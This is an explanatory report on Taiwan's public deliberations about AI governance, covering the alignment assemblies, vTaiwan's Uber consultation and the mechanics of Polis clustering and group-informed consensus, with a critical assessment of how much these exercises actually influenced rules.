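# Taiwan's alignment assemblies and public deliberation on how AI should behave

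## What are alignment assemblies, and who has run them in Taiwan?

In an alignment assembly, members of the public deliberate on how artificial intelligence (AI) should behave, or on the rules that governments and companies should set for it. The name comes from the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit that began this work in February 2023. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, then under Audrey Tang, became an official partner of CIP that May. Since then, the ministry, several university teams and a community of volunteers have asked people in Taiwan about AI through open online votes and in-person discussions in Taipei and Tainan. One exercise involved 447 people, most of whom had answered a randomly sent text message.

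### What "alignment" means

Alignment means making an AI system behave as people intend and by norms they accept. It involves two problems that are easily confused. Deciding whether a chatbot should respond to a disputed political question with one answer, lay out several, or decline is a normative problem, which engineering skill does not settle. Getting the model to follow that decision reliably, even when users try to talk it out of the rule, is a technical problem.

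*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) makes the same distinction and puts the best-known training methods on the technical side. Developers can train a model on human ratings of its answers, or on a "constitution", a written list of principles. Both methods get norms into the model, but neither settles who should do the rating or write the list. Research has also leaned toward the technical side, and *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of the field, warns that this focus neglects the question of which values to build in and who gets to decide.

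Alignment assemblies address the normative problem. The case for taking it to the public rather than to moral philosophers rests on a claim in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) that the task is to find principles people widely consider fair, which makes the problem "political not metaphysical". If so, the engineers who build a model have no special authority over its norms. The paper also warns that the normative and technical problems are not fully independent, because how developers build AI affects which values they can load into it.

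An answer to the normative problem can also become outdated. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that what people want from AI may change. Someone also has to build the answer into a model or a law. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) objects that the two-way split hides the institutions on which this depends, which is a strong objection in Taiwan's case.

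### CIP and its partnership with the ministry

In *We should all get to decide what to do about AI*, the Collective Intelligence Project explained that "alignment" meant bringing technology into line with collective values, and "assemblies" meant gathering "regular people", online or in person, to talk about what they need, hope for and fear from AI. This sense of alignment is broader than the one engineers use, because it covers laws and company policies as well as how models behave. Taiwan's exercises dealt mostly with laws and policies.

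The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) argued that by default a few firms, their investors and slow-moving regulators would settle the direction of AI. It wanted to bring public views directly to AI laboratories and policymakers within months, and started with OpenAI and Anthropic. Its review of the first nine months, *Alignment Assemblies* (2023), lists what an organiser has to fix beforehand: the outcome to change, the people to convene, the scope of the discussion, and the tools. The idea was to tie each assembly to a concrete decision. Taiwan's first exercise was tied to a small one: how to revise the entry rules of the Ideathon, the ministry's public contest for ideas, now that entrants could use generative AI (software that produces text, images or sound on request). The exercise also took up the much broader question of how government policy as a whole should respond to generative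 AI.

The Ministry of Digital Affairs (2023) announced the partnership on 25 May 2023. It promised a dialogue called "Democratizing AI Futures", starting with the Ideathon in July and deliberative workshops in August. The cabinet was drafting the AI Basic Act, a framework law on AI, and the ministry expected the exercise to yield "important information" for policymakers and technology developers, but it did not commit to adopting any of the results. It used similar language in March 2024, when the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *The moda hosts online citizens' deliberative assembly* mentioned "important references" for AI policy.

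Other statements went further. In the roadmap in its *Alignment Assemblies*, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) planned for the Taiwanese results to go "into policy over the next year". After the workshops, Tang announced in the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Moda Holds Deliberative Workshops to Discuss Development and Ethical Issues* that the discussions would also help "to adjust the language model", and in a separate conversation Tang looked forward to evaluation criteria that society would help to set. The stated purpose also became more ambitious. CIP's goal in the May 2023 release was to let everyone "influence" the direction of AI, whereas the ministry's own goal, on its standing project page *Alignment Assemblies*, is for everyone to "determine" it.

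The university team that ran the workshops was much more cautious. In the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *moda 官網 CIP 資訊*, a working draft of the results page, the team warned that a deliberation cannot guarantee any effect on policy, because the effect depends on what the responsible agency does afterwards. It added that participants seldom have the energy to keep checking.

Tang, it should be said, stood on both sides of the partnership. CIP's essay lists the minister among the five members of its alignment assemblies team, and the ministry's release claims joint credit for starting the project at the Summit for Democracy, an international meeting, in March 2023. When the ministry and CIP praise each other's results, they are not independent witnesses. (Even the founding story varies a little. The release credits CIP to Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, while the launch post by Siddarth,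 Huang and Wang adds Jasmine Wang.)

### The other organisers

Tang, a civic hacker before entering government, became Taiwan's first digital minister in 2022 and left the post in May 2024. Tang is now cyber ambassador, according to the Boston Global Forum's *Audrey Tang calls for AI to be trained in spirit of cooperation* (2026). Tang told TIME in 2023 that with assemblies "it's not just a few engineers in the top labs deciding" how AI behaves. This reflects plurality, the view that technology should help different communities cooperate without making them alike.

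The National Science and Technology Council (NSTC) is the competent authority under the AI Basic Act. It also runs TAIDE, a family of language models that Taiwan adapted to local needs with public money. The NSTC's minister attended the Tainan workshop. According to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan to establish national AI strategy committee* (2026), the NSTC leads the drafting of national AI guidelines, while the digital ministry develops a framework for classifying risks.

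g0v (pronounced "gov zero") is Taiwan's non-governmental community of civic-technology volunteers. Its members started vTaiwan, which *Exploring Generative AI in vTaiwan* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes as a way of collecting public opinion, facilitated by "an open community".

The ministry hired universities to do much of the work. National Chengchi University's Center for Innovative Democracy and Sustainability ran the 2023 workshops. National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University's Institute of Science, Technology and Society ran the March 2024 assembly with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, whose online platform hosted the discussions. In Stanford's method, called deliberative polling, organisers survey a sample of the public before and after it reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups and questions experts. Yang Ming Chiao Tung and Stanford had already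 held a nationwide online deliberation on "responsible AI innovation" in 2022, before CIP began its assemblies.

### Three ways of asking the public

Taiwan has used three forms of public input, and the results of each support different claims.

In an open consultation, an agency publishes a question or a draft and anyone may comment. Join, the government's participation platform, works this way for draft laws. People don't have to read each other's comments, and nobody selects who comments. A consultation can turn up an objection the drafters missed, but it cannot show how many people share it.

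In self-selected deliberation, those who turn up also respond to one another. On Polis, an online tool, people vote on short statements that other participants have written. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' 2023 Polis vote on generative AI had drawn 403 voters by 1 August, and 95 people attended the workshops that followed. Most of the 95 were Ideathon entrants who had volunteered, and the organisers invited the rest as experts. More than six in ten worked in digital technology or design, and about 87 per cent were under 50. The ministry's *Democratizing AI Futures Deliberative Workshops* nonetheless calls such participants "sufficient to serve as the legitimate foundation" for national governance. Its later admission of how they were recruited is more credible than that claim. On the same page, it defends the choice by arguing that questions about AI in practice need people who have used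 or built it, and that citizens without that experience may have little to go on. That is a reason to value the participants' advice, but it does not make them representative.

For the March 2024 assembly, the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens' Deliberative Assembly* reports that 200,000 text messages went to random recipients and drew 1,760 valid responses. From these respondents, the organisers selected people to match the population by gender, age and place of residence. They put the 447 who attended into 44 small groups, 12 of them made up of people who work with digital tools. The written plan also called for recruiting about 50 digital industry professionals outside the random draw.

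Tang has since called this procedure a "lottocracy" and likened the participants to jurors. The comparison is somewhat generous, because jurors get a summons, whereas fewer than one in a hundred of the people texted here gave a valid response. Those who replied probably cared more about AI, or trusted the government more, than those who ignored the message, and matching by age and residence does not correct for this. Even so, this is much the strongest of the three designs for estimating what the wider public might think after discussion.

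CIP thinks some decisions call for the people most affected rather than a representative sample. That seems fair, as long as the organisers claim to speak for those people and not for the country.

### The exercises, 2023 to 2026

- March 2023: Tang and CIP launch the alignment assemblies at the Summit for Democracy, where a pilot asks participants about generative AI and democracy.
- July to September 2023: the ministry holds its Polis vote, then workshops in Taipei on 26 August and Tainan on 2 September.
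- Autumn 2023: vTaiwan, with the British think tank Chatham House and others, invites people into a discussion of AI governance under an OpenAI grant, with that autumn's AI summit in view.
- December 2023: vTaiwan's slides list the AI Basic Act and a guideline on generative AI as topics for 2024.
- 23 March 2024: the 447 deliberate on AI and information integrity, meaning the accuracy, traceability and trustworthiness of what people meet online.
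- 17 April 2024: the ministry meets Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to discuss some of the same issues.
- 29 October 2025: the ministry holds a symposium on "sovereign AI", which the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *International AI Expert Exchange* records as a meeting of experts.
- 23 December 2025: the legislature passes the AI Basic Act, which comes into force in January 2026.
- 20 May 2026: the Institute for Information Industry convenes a dialogue on AI companies' web crawlers, the programs that collect training data. Wang (2026), in *Representing Wikimedia Taiwan in Taiwan's AI Policy Dialogue*, describes groups of fact-checkers, data companies, lawyers and other interested parties.

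The meetings of October 2025 and May 2026 are on the list because they informed AI policy, but they gathered experts and organisations and were not assemblies of the public. Tang has spoken of having "hosted four assemblies" that were "pivotal in shaping AI policy", but that total includes CIP's work with OpenAI and Anthropic, for which CIP recruited samples of the United States public. The ministry itself held two of the listed deliberations in Taiwan, the 2023 vote with its workshops and the March 2024 assembly.

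### Four grades of influence

"Pivotal" is also a claim about effects. In its 2023 review, CIP conceded that most participatory exercises, including its own, were "advisory", relied on voluntary commitments and created little accountability. Such exercises may still have influence, but "influence" can mean anything from a filed report to a rewritten law, so it helps to separate four grades of it.

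1. Collected: an organiser gathered the public's views and recorded them. The 2023 Polis vote did at least this much.
2. Answered: officials or developers responded to the views. At the meeting of 17 April 2024, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs, Meta and OpenAI gave preliminary agreement to submit language models to the AI Evaluation Center, a testing body that the ministry had opened in December 2023. That counts as an answer, though agreeing to a test leaves the model as it was.
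3. Changed: a law, a guideline, a test or a model came to differ from its earlier version in the direction that participants had asked for.
4. Caused: the change would not have happened without the exercise.

Organisers can document the first two grades from their own files. Showing a change requires the text or the model from before and after. Showing that the assembly caused the change also requires a draft that lacked the provision when the public met, some record that the drafters drew on what the public told them, and reason to doubt that pressure from ministers, companies or foreign laws was already leading towards the same change.

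## How did g0v and vTaiwan bring the public into rule-making?

Taiwan's government had consulted the public online about taxis, company law and alcohol sales for years before anyone consulted the public about AI. Volunteers from g0v built the process, called vTaiwan, at a minister's request. Its 2015 consultation on Uber became widely cited abroad as an example of digital democracy. Officials, a watchdog and Uber left records of that case that make it possible to check how much the public's views affected the outcome.

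### From a budget website to an occupied parliament

g0v began with irritation at an advertisement. In autumn 2012 the government released a 40-second film about its economic plan that contained nothing about the plan. According to g0v's *零時政府的第一年* ("g0v's first year"), so many viewers reported it that YouTube's automatic system removed it as a scam and suspended the cabinet's channel for two days. The film returned on 19 October, the eve of a 24-hour programming contest. Four contestants dropped their e-commerce project and built a site that displayed the central government's budget as interactive charts, with each item open to rating by the public. They won NT$50,000, spent it on a hackathon (a meeting where volunteers build software together) and registered the domain g0v.tw.

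Taiwanese government web addresses end in gov.tw. Anyone who changes the "o" to a zero reaches the g0v volunteers' version of a ministry's site, where one exists. Programmers call a separately developed copy a "fork". Tang has explained that g0v requires open licences for all its projects so that ministries can merge forks they like back into their own work, and some did. About 200 people met every two months at the national academy, which Tang valued as neutral ground.

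In the Sunflower Movement of March 2014, students occupied the legislature to protest a trade agreement with China. New Bloom (2017) recounts that g0v volunteers helped with the internet connection inside the building and gathered documents and foreign press coverage on shared pages. Afterwards, according to MIT Technology Review, President Ma Ying-jeou's government invited activists to create a platform to help it communicate better with young people. Participedia traces the platform to a g0v hackathon in December 2014, where Jaclyn Tsai, a minister without portfolio, asked for a place for "rational discussion and deliberation" of national policy. The volunteers released vTaiwan a month later, according to Increment's *Case study*. Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber* reports that they modelled it on RegulationRoom, a Cornell University project.

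The government's own platform, Join, also dates from 2015, according to Chen's *Taiwan's E-Participation in Public Policy*. *vTaiwan*, an account by the Computational Democracy Project, the organisation behind Polis, credits Join to Tang's government office, the Public Digital Innovation Service. That office cannot have created Join, because Tang entered the cabinet only in 2016. Join was for the general public and covered policy at every stage, from petitions to finished drafts. vTaiwan was used early, while a rule was still undecided, to seek rough agreement among the people the rule would affect.

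### Who acts at each stage

A vTaiwan case has four stages, which the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *How Public Participation Can Improve AI Governance* calls proposal, opinion collection, deliberation and realisation. The paper's writer, Peter Cui, is a vTaiwan contributor. An older project page called the last stage "legislation", which implied a stronger outcome.

At the proposal stage, volunteers defined the issue and worked out whom it affected. A topic had to concern a law or regulation, and most of the people affected had to be online. The work was mundane. In g0v's public chat log from July 2018, one volunteer asked whether anyone had the invitee list for two focus groups that month, and another replied that she had emailed to ask and was waiting.

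Opinion collection is open to everyone and lasts several weeks. The volunteers identify the views that most people share and those that divide them, and invite the responsible authorities to reply. Under the early rules, ministries guaranteed an answer within seven days. The affected parties then deliberate on the contested points. At the realisation stage, the results go into a report or a draft rule. What happens next depends on the state, since volunteers cannot issue a regulation or table a bill.

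The process ran as designed in a 2015 case on closely held companies, which have few shareholders. Discussion opened on 1 February, a public consultation meeting took place on 12 March, and a working group formed five days later. The legislature received a draft law on 1 May and passed it that summer.

The Computational Democracy Project describes participation in vTaiwan by staff of the responsible agencies as "mandatory". The Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Trailblazers of Digital Participation* objects that the government can refuse to discuss an issue on vTaiwan at all. Both can be true if agencies have to take part only after they accept a case. Even then, they must attend and respond, but they don't have to adopt what participants agree on.

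### The Uber consultation of 2015

Uber started in Taipei in July 2013, registered as an information business. Taxi associations complained a year later, and the highway authority began fining the company in September 2014. A 2018 report by the Control Yuan, Taiwan's government watchdog, records a meeting in January 2015 at which the transport ministry gave Uber three conditions. Uber would get no exception to the rules separating private from commercial vehicles, the ministry had authority over its transport business, and it had to pay tax on its Taiwanese income.

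vTaiwan's usual process did not suit this case. Its legitimacy, Tang later explained, rested on having every domestic party show up and agree on a working group. So the volunteers tried Polis. The Computational Democracy Project calls this the first test of vTaiwan, but it was only the first test of Polis there. Jaclyn Tsai introduced the Uber meeting as "vTaiwan 2.0", and one official at the table mentioned that it was his sixth.

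Uber's analysis of the results dates the voting to 17 July to 15 August 2015. The consultation page, reproduced in Rey's *UberX 自用車載客*, asked whether UberX, the service using private cars, should follow the same laws as taxis and rental firms. Statements had to begin "I feel", and a note explained that the system was not for counting heads. Published counts of participants differ. The lowest and best documented is in Moats and Tseng's *Sorting a Public*, which uses the platform's daily data and gives 1,737 participants, 196 comments and 47,539 votes. Shareable gives 3,000 participants, and g0v's *vTaiwan project (info) page* gives more than 4,000.

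A statement by a participant named Irvin Chen won 95 per cent support across all groups, according to *How has the discussion on Uber evolved in vTaiwan?*, nishio's notes on Tang's account. Chen asked the government to use the occasion to make the taxi industry improve its management, so that drivers and riders would enjoy service as good as Uber's. Participants also widely agreed that regulation should be fair and not protect vested interests, and that Uber should pay tax in a way that would convince the public. The moderator admitted that some of the six joint recommendations contradicted each other.

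On 27 August 2015, officials from the transport, finance and economic ministries met with Uber, the fleet operator Taiwan Taxi, a taxi trade association and several academics. A full transcript is available on archive.tw (2015), a public archive of such records. Shareable, citing Tang, reports that 1,875 people "attended". The transcript mentions almost a hundred online viewers at the start and nearly 200 at the end, so Shareable's figure may include people who watched the recording.

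The ministry and Uber got 15 minutes each, and Taiwan Taxi was due about the same. The ministry's official argued that Uber ran a transport business because it set the prices, trained the drivers and sent them to passengers. He added that cities already had too many taxis. Uber cited the Polis results, in which it said 80 to 90 per cent wanted new regulations, and described its business as matching passengers with cars that sit parked most of the day. Its lawyer agreed with the moderator that the main obstacle was the rules on vehicles, not professional licences for drivers. Taiwan Taxi complained that its drivers had to charge by the meter while Uber could raise prices at busy times, and said it would compete if the rules let better taxis charge more.

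One participant repeatedly asked which insurer provided the NT$20 million of cover that Uber advertised, but nobody had brought the policy. Tsai closed the meeting by asking Uber to disclose its income in Taiwan and to make clear who would pay claims. The parties did not vote or sign anything, and the moderator described the exercise as still "stage zero". The only follow-up promised on the consultation page was to ask the ministry for a response and then decide whether to open the next stage.

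### From the meeting to the rule

The online deliberation took place in 2015. The Naumann Foundation article places it in 2019, which is the year of a later regulation. The two Control Yuan reports, with press and company records, give this sequence:

- 24 November 2015: Uber's head for Asia-Pacific promises the cabinet that the company will arrange insurance, pay tax and seek a lawful way to operate. The watchdog found that no concrete steps followed.
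- February 2016: a higher court overturns a ruling that had stopped the ministry from banning Uber outright, according to FPRI's *Uber’s Taiwan Trauma* (2017).
- July and August 2016: some 2,000 taxis protest in Taipei, and the government announces that it may order Uber to leave, as Toh (2016), in *Taiwan Says It May Order Uber to Exit the Market*, reported.
- 25 October 2016: the ministry completes the rules for a new category, "diversified taxis". The first go into service in Kaohsiung at the end of December.
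- 6 January 2017: the maximum fine for unlicensed operation rises from NT$150,000 to NT$25 million. Uber receives 43 fines totalling NT$1.03 billion in five weeks, and suspends its private-car service on 10 February.
- 13 April 2017: Uber returns, working with rental companies that supply car and driver.
- 6 June 2019: article 103-1 of the transport regulations makes rental cars booked this way charge by the hour or day, with a one-hour minimum.
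- October 2019: the ministry allows diversified taxis to use fares quoted by an app in place of a meter, and Uber agrees to switch to them.

A diversified taxi cannot be yellow, cruise for passengers or wait at a rank. It takes bookings only, and passengers see the driver's details, the estimated fare and other riders' ratings. Operators set their own fares within an approved range. These rules fit the statement that won 95 per cent support, and they are even closer to what Taiwan Taxi asked for in the meeting. By the grades set out earlier, the rules changed in the direction participants wanted.

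It is much less certain that the consultation caused the change. Tang has called the new category "part of the 2015 consultation's result", and Moats and Tseng accept that the ministry used the consensus when it revised the regulations. But according to the transcript, the ministry's official said before the open discussion began that the government was already working on "high-grade taxis". Tang says people agreed on tax, visible registration and insurance, and the ministry had insisted on tax and transport regulation that January. Neither Control Yuan report mentions vTaiwan. The consultation most likely strengthened the case for loosening the taxi rules as well as punishing Uber.

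Tang's account of how Uber came to comply has also changed. In an early account, Tang acknowledged that UberX "did not yet meet these promises". In a later one, Tang said Uber became a taxi company "not because we forced them to" but because social norms required it. That is hard to reconcile with a billion Taiwan dollars in fines. The 2019 regulation that ended the rental-car arrangement did not come from vTaiwan either. The ministry ran its own 60-day consultation, and Uber complained in *Service Continues* that drivers, rental companies, consumers and platforms had been shut out. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2019) called the exclusion of Uber the proposal's "unstated purpose".

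The number of diversified taxis grew slowly at first. In April 2018 only 1,112 were on the road, 1.3 per cent of all taxis. By the end of February 2020 there were 9,934, almost 11 per cent, according to the later Control Yuan report. Of these, 3,798 were converted Uber rental cars.

### How many rules came out of it?

Supporters have credited vTaiwan with "half a dozen laws" and with "over 20 legislative reviews". These are different measures, because a legislative review can end in a law, a regulation, a report or nothing. The larger figure, which comes from the Naumann Foundation article, probably goes back to g0v's project page, where volunteers counted 26 cases by the end of February 2018 and reported that 80 per cent of them, or about 21, had led to "some decisive government action". That description is the volunteers' own, and it could include actions well short of a binding rule.

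At least two cases, the company law and the taxi regulations, ended in binding rules. There are probably more, but nobody has published a total. Cui said in People Powered's *vTaiwan’s hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI* (2025) that the volunteers have no "concrete quantitative data" on how many policies they have directly shaped. Instead, they look at whether officials cite their discussions or invite them back.

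Critics objected that the state never had to act. Tang replied that a consensus of everyone affected creates its own pressure: "They could not ignore us." Tang also described vTaiwan more modestly to MIT Technology Review, as "civil society learning the functions of the government and, to a degree, collaborating". On that view, a case can succeed without producing a rule. But *vTaiwan*, a paper by Hsiao, Lin and colleagues including Tang, presents the process as a way to "craft national digital legislation", and by that standard the lack of any obligation is a serious weakness. Pressure from a consensus works when a minister wants an answer, as Tsai did, but not on an issue that the government declines to bring to vTaiwan.

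### The stop after 2019 and the restart

Cui gives three reasons for the halt: members left, the government chose other ways to consult, and the pandemic came. The topic list in the slides by Lin and colleagues suggests that the decline began earlier. It has twelve topics for 2015, four for 2016, seven for 2017 and none for 2018, although the chat log shows volunteers in July 2018 comparing draft laws on intimate images shared without consent, a topic from the year before. The later topics are electric scooters in 2019 and open parliament in 2020. The decline was well under way by 2018, so the pandemic cannot explain it. The loss of official interest is a better explanation, since the sharpest drop came in 2016, the year Ma's government left office.

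Because vTaiwan was open source, other contributors were able to relaunch it in 2023 as a community project, with an OpenAI grant for work on AI. It no longer has direct government support. People Powered found that it had five to seven active contributors in 2025, who ran events that drew about 50 people each. Its mailing list had 200,000 names in 2020.

A vTaiwan event in December 2024 dealt with the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act (the Anti-Fraud Act), which had already become law that July. The volunteers worried that the push against fraud had crowded out concern for human rights. Most participants at their events were well educated and between 20 and 40, so the organisers added online participation to reach people in other cities. Afterwards they submitted a proposal through Join, the government's own platform. The proposal passed the threshold of support, and a follow-up meeting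 was due in October 2025.

The volunteers use language models, including ChatGPT and Claude, to save labour. After a Polis vote, a model summarises what each group believes and why the groups might disagree, and participants discuss the most divisive statements at a meeting. Volunteers have also used models to check that discussion for signs that people have begun to understand each other or agree. Participants vote on whether the summaries represent them fairly, and they can refuse to let a model use their opinions to generate new ones.

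That check matters because the models make mistakes, and they do worse in Traditional Chinese. At one event, the volunteers had a model remove offensive or emotional wording from comments to make them easier to discuss. One comment contained the word 車手, which can mean a driver but also someone who withdraws money for a fraud ring. The model replaced it with "basic labor of the fraud gangsters", which changed what the person had said and confused the other participants.

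### What moved into government

Tang's career is the clearest link between g0v and the state. Tang worked on g0v's dictionary project and helped moderate the Uber meeting as a volunteer before joining the cabinet in 2016. The government also approached the volunteers, as when Jaclyn Tsai came to a hackathon to ask for help. In 2018, vTaiwan's volunteers met at the Social Innovation Lab, a government-backed venue in Taipei.

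Publishing full transcripts also became a ministry habit. The Uber meeting had a stenographer, and years later Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs posted press interviews word for word, including *Interview with The Der Spiegel*. Transcripts preserve remarks such as the one about "high-grade taxis", so anyone can check the organisers' later claims against them. Open data also spread from g0v to the government. The volunteers had started by making official figures usable, and their open licences allowed the government to adopt the results, including, as Tang recounts on archive.tw, the budget charts they began with.

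## How does Polis find agreement, and what do its results show?

Polis sorts participants into groups by how they vote, then looks for statements that all the groups support. Its developers began work in 2012 and, according to Participedia, opened the source code in 2016 after requests from Taiwan's government. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), who all belonged to the organisations that make the software, give the fullest description of the method in *Polis*. In the largest outside check, *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) analysed the vote records of 119 Polis conversations. Gelauff is a research affiliate of the Stanford lab behind deliberative polling, a rival method, but did this work in a personal capacity.

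### From votes to groups

An organiser starts by writing a prompt and some "seed" statements, so that the first people to arrive have something to vote on. The median organiser in Gelauff's collection wrote 23 seeds. The prompt should be open-ended, and Small and colleagues advise against yes-or-no questions and leading ones such as "Should we ban all guns?"

Each participant sees one statement at a time and chooses agree, disagree or pass. Anyone can add a statement of up to 140 characters, but nobody can reply to one. Polis's makers left out replies so that individuals could not take the conversation off topic. As a result, participants never have to give a reason or respond to anyone else's.

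Under Polis's strict moderation setting, nobody sees a new statement until a moderator accepts it. Otherwise, the statement appears at once and a moderator can remove it later.

Polis picks the next statement for each voter by a weighted lottery. A statement's weight rises if people tend to agree with it, if few pass on it, and if votes on it help tell participants apart. A bonus for new statements multiplies the weight by nine at first, by five after five votes and by three after ten. The software then squares the result, which exaggerates the differences between statements.

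Polis puts the votes into a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. An agree counts as +1, a disagree as −1 and a pass as 0. Most cells are empty at first because few people vote on every statement, so Polis fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It generally leaves out anyone who has cast fewer than seven votes.

With 100 statements, each person's votes are a position in a space of 100 dimensions. Principal component analysis, a standard technique, finds the two directions along which participants differ most and uses them as the axes of a flat map. People who vote alike land close together. Those who voted on only a few statements land too near the centre because their rows consist mostly of averages, so Polis multiplies their distance from the centre by the square root of (all statements ÷ statements they voted on). For someone who voted on 25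 of the 100 statements, that distance is doubled. Small and colleagues concede that this correction is "somewhat ad hoc" and that the weighted lottery breaks its assumptions.

In the Uber vote of 2015, the map left out more than 70 per cent of the variation in votes. Its first direction, roughly for or against Uber, captured 22 per cent, and its second captured 6.2 per cent.

A second technique, k-means, divides the people on the map into groups. It places a chosen number of centres, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Polis tries this with two, three, four and five centres. It chooses the number that gives groups whose members are most similar to each other and least similar to people in other groups, but only after that number has come out best four times in a row.

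None of these steps uses the wording of the statements, so Polis works as well in Traditional Chinese as in English, but it cannot detect when two participants have made the same point in different words.

### Group-informed consensus

Polis ranks statements in two ways. The first finds "representative" statements, which members of one group are much more likely to support, or reject, than everyone else is. The second looks for common ground, using a score that Polis's makers call group-informed consensus. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy* defines "representative" in almost the opposite way, as being liked across different groups.

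To calculate this score, Polis takes the number of agrees in each group plus 1 and divides it by the number of votes plus 2. It then multiplies the groups' results together. The added 1 and 2 give a group with no votes a neutral value of one half. They also pull results based on very few votes toward one half, so three agrees out of three votes give 4/5 instead of 1. A pass counts as a vote, so it lowers the score as much as a disagreement does.

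Suppose that Polis has found one group of 80 people and another of 20, and that everyone has voted on two statements.

| | Group of 80 | Group of 20 | Overall agreement | Group-informed consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 76 agree | 4 agree | 80% | 77/82 × 5/22 ≈ 0.21 |
| Statement 2 | 56 agree | 14 agree | 70% | 57/82 × 15/22 ≈ 0.47 |

An ordinary poll would rank Statement 1 first, but Polis ranks Statement 2 first because four in five members of the smaller group did not agree with Statement 1. Polis multiplies the groups' values, and none can exceed 1, so Statement 1 cannot score higher than the smaller group's value of about 0.23. If the larger group doubled to 160 people and voted in the same proportions, the score would barely change, remaining at about 0.21.

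The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains that this is deliberate. The measure favours an option with 70 to 80 per cent support in every group over one that large groups can push through alone. This choice is as much political as technical, because it protects a small group defending a privilege as well as a minority with a serious grievance. The makers can reply that the score only ranks statements and doesn't block any, which is true as long as officials don't treat a low score as a veto.

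A score of 0.47 means that 70 per cent of each of the two groups agreed, though it is easy to misread as minority support. Three groups at 70 per cent would give roughly 0.34, so scores from conversations with different numbers of groups are not comparable. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) uses a simpler measure, the lowest level of agreement in any group, which would give the two statements 20 and 70 per cent. This measure is easier to explain, but it ignores how much the other groups agree.

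Both measures depend on how Polis divides participants into groups. Suppose it had divided the same 100 people into two groups of 50, with each statement's supporters spread evenly between them. Statement 1 would have 40 agrees in each group and score 0.62, while Statement 2 would have 35 in each and score 0.48. The statements' ranking would reverse without anyone changing a vote. The Computational Democracy Project acknowledges that the measure "can vary significantly" with the choice of groups.

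### How reliable are the groups?

This matters because organisers often lead with the number of groups, as if it were a finding about the public. Gelauff tried to reproduce the groups that Polis had reported but could not, because each calculation starts from where the previous one ended and the exported data contain only the final state. When Gelauff recalculated from the final votes alone, the number of groups matched Polis's in 70 of 112 conversations, was higher in 33 and was lower in 9. Gelauff claims only that the new figures are different, not that they are better.

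Polis also always divides participants into at least two groups, even if they largely agree, so a reported split is not in itself evidence of a divided public. It reported exactly two groups in three quarters of the conversations where the number was recorded. The most it can report is five. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) gives that number for vTaiwan's deliberation on AI regulation, though there may have been more or fewer camps.

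Gelauff advises organisers to run their own analysis once voting has closed. A statement that nearly everybody supports will usually still count as agreement if the groups are redrawn, but one that depends on a particular boundary, like those in the example, may not.

### Who votes, and on which statements?

Most Polis participants are volunteers. Small and colleagues say that organisers of the Uber vote stopped recruiting once they had at least as many participants as a typical opinion poll. That is a weak defence, because a large group of volunteers can still be unrepresentative. The organisers also bought Facebook advertisements to balance participants by region and gender, which helps somewhat.

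A better defence is that vTaiwan aimed for what *Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023) calls the "voices in the room", rather than a representative sample of the population. Organisers could list the parties to the taxi dispute, but this is much harder for AI, which affects nearly everyone. Group-informed consensus doesn't solve this problem, because the calculation only includes people who vote and so can't protect a minority that stays away. Organisers can, however, use Polis with a recruited sample, as Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project did with about 1,000 Americans.

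Even those who take part see only some of the statements. In Gelauff's data, the median conversation had 128 statements, and a typical participant cast about 30 votes on a first visit. People who come early miss statements added later unless they return, and only about 8.5 per cent could be identified as returning. The gaps can be larger in big conversations. *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (2026) uses an Austrian conversation on energy with 1,756 participants and 1,039 statements, in which the 133,048 votes cast were about 7 per cent of those possible.

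Researchers have tried to predict the missing votes, but predictions that are right on average could still erase a small group. The same paper proposes judging them by whether the groups found in the real votes remain once the gaps are filled, and by whether they are equally accurate for different kinds of people.

*Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots* (2025) searched 18 Polis datasets for a short list of statements that would give as many participants as possible at least one they approved of. Its tests assumed, pessimistically, that people would disapprove of every statement they had not seen. Because 56.3 per cent of the votes cast were approvals, it concluded that a list covering most participants should be achievable in practice, provided the votes cast are typical of how people would have voted on the remaining statements. That is a big assumption, because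 the lottery is more likely to show people statements that others already like.

Organisers can also offer fewer statements. Gelauff found 48 conversations in which participants tended to vote on most of the statements. The median participant in these voted on 93 per cent of the available statements, compared with 15 per cent in 64 more open conversations, and cast more votes in the same amount of time (33 compared with 27). But participants had a narrower agenda, because these conversations had a median of only 85 statements, compared with 208 in the others.

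An organiser who wanted a particular result could write seed statements that favour it and reject participants' statements that go against it. About half of the conversations used strict moderation, and moderators rejected roughly 45 per cent of all the statements participants submitted. Polis doesn't notify participants of what happened to their statements.

Gelauff found some evidence that this is not the usual pattern. About 70 per cent of opening seed statements won majority agreement, compared with 84 per cent of the participants' own approved statements, so organisers were not simply choosing statements that most people would support. When people had voted on a statement before a moderator removed it, they chose "pass" more often than on comparable statements, but did not disagree significantly more often. That is what one would expect if moderators were mostly removing unclear or irrelevant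 material. The comparison excludes statements that moderators rejected before anyone could vote on them.

Small and colleagues admit that Polis relies on "benevolent moderators". A public record of each moderation decision would be a sounder basis than moderators' goodwill. Devine and colleagues logged their decisions, but the standard Polis export gives only the final status of each statement, not when it was decided.

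### Easy agreement

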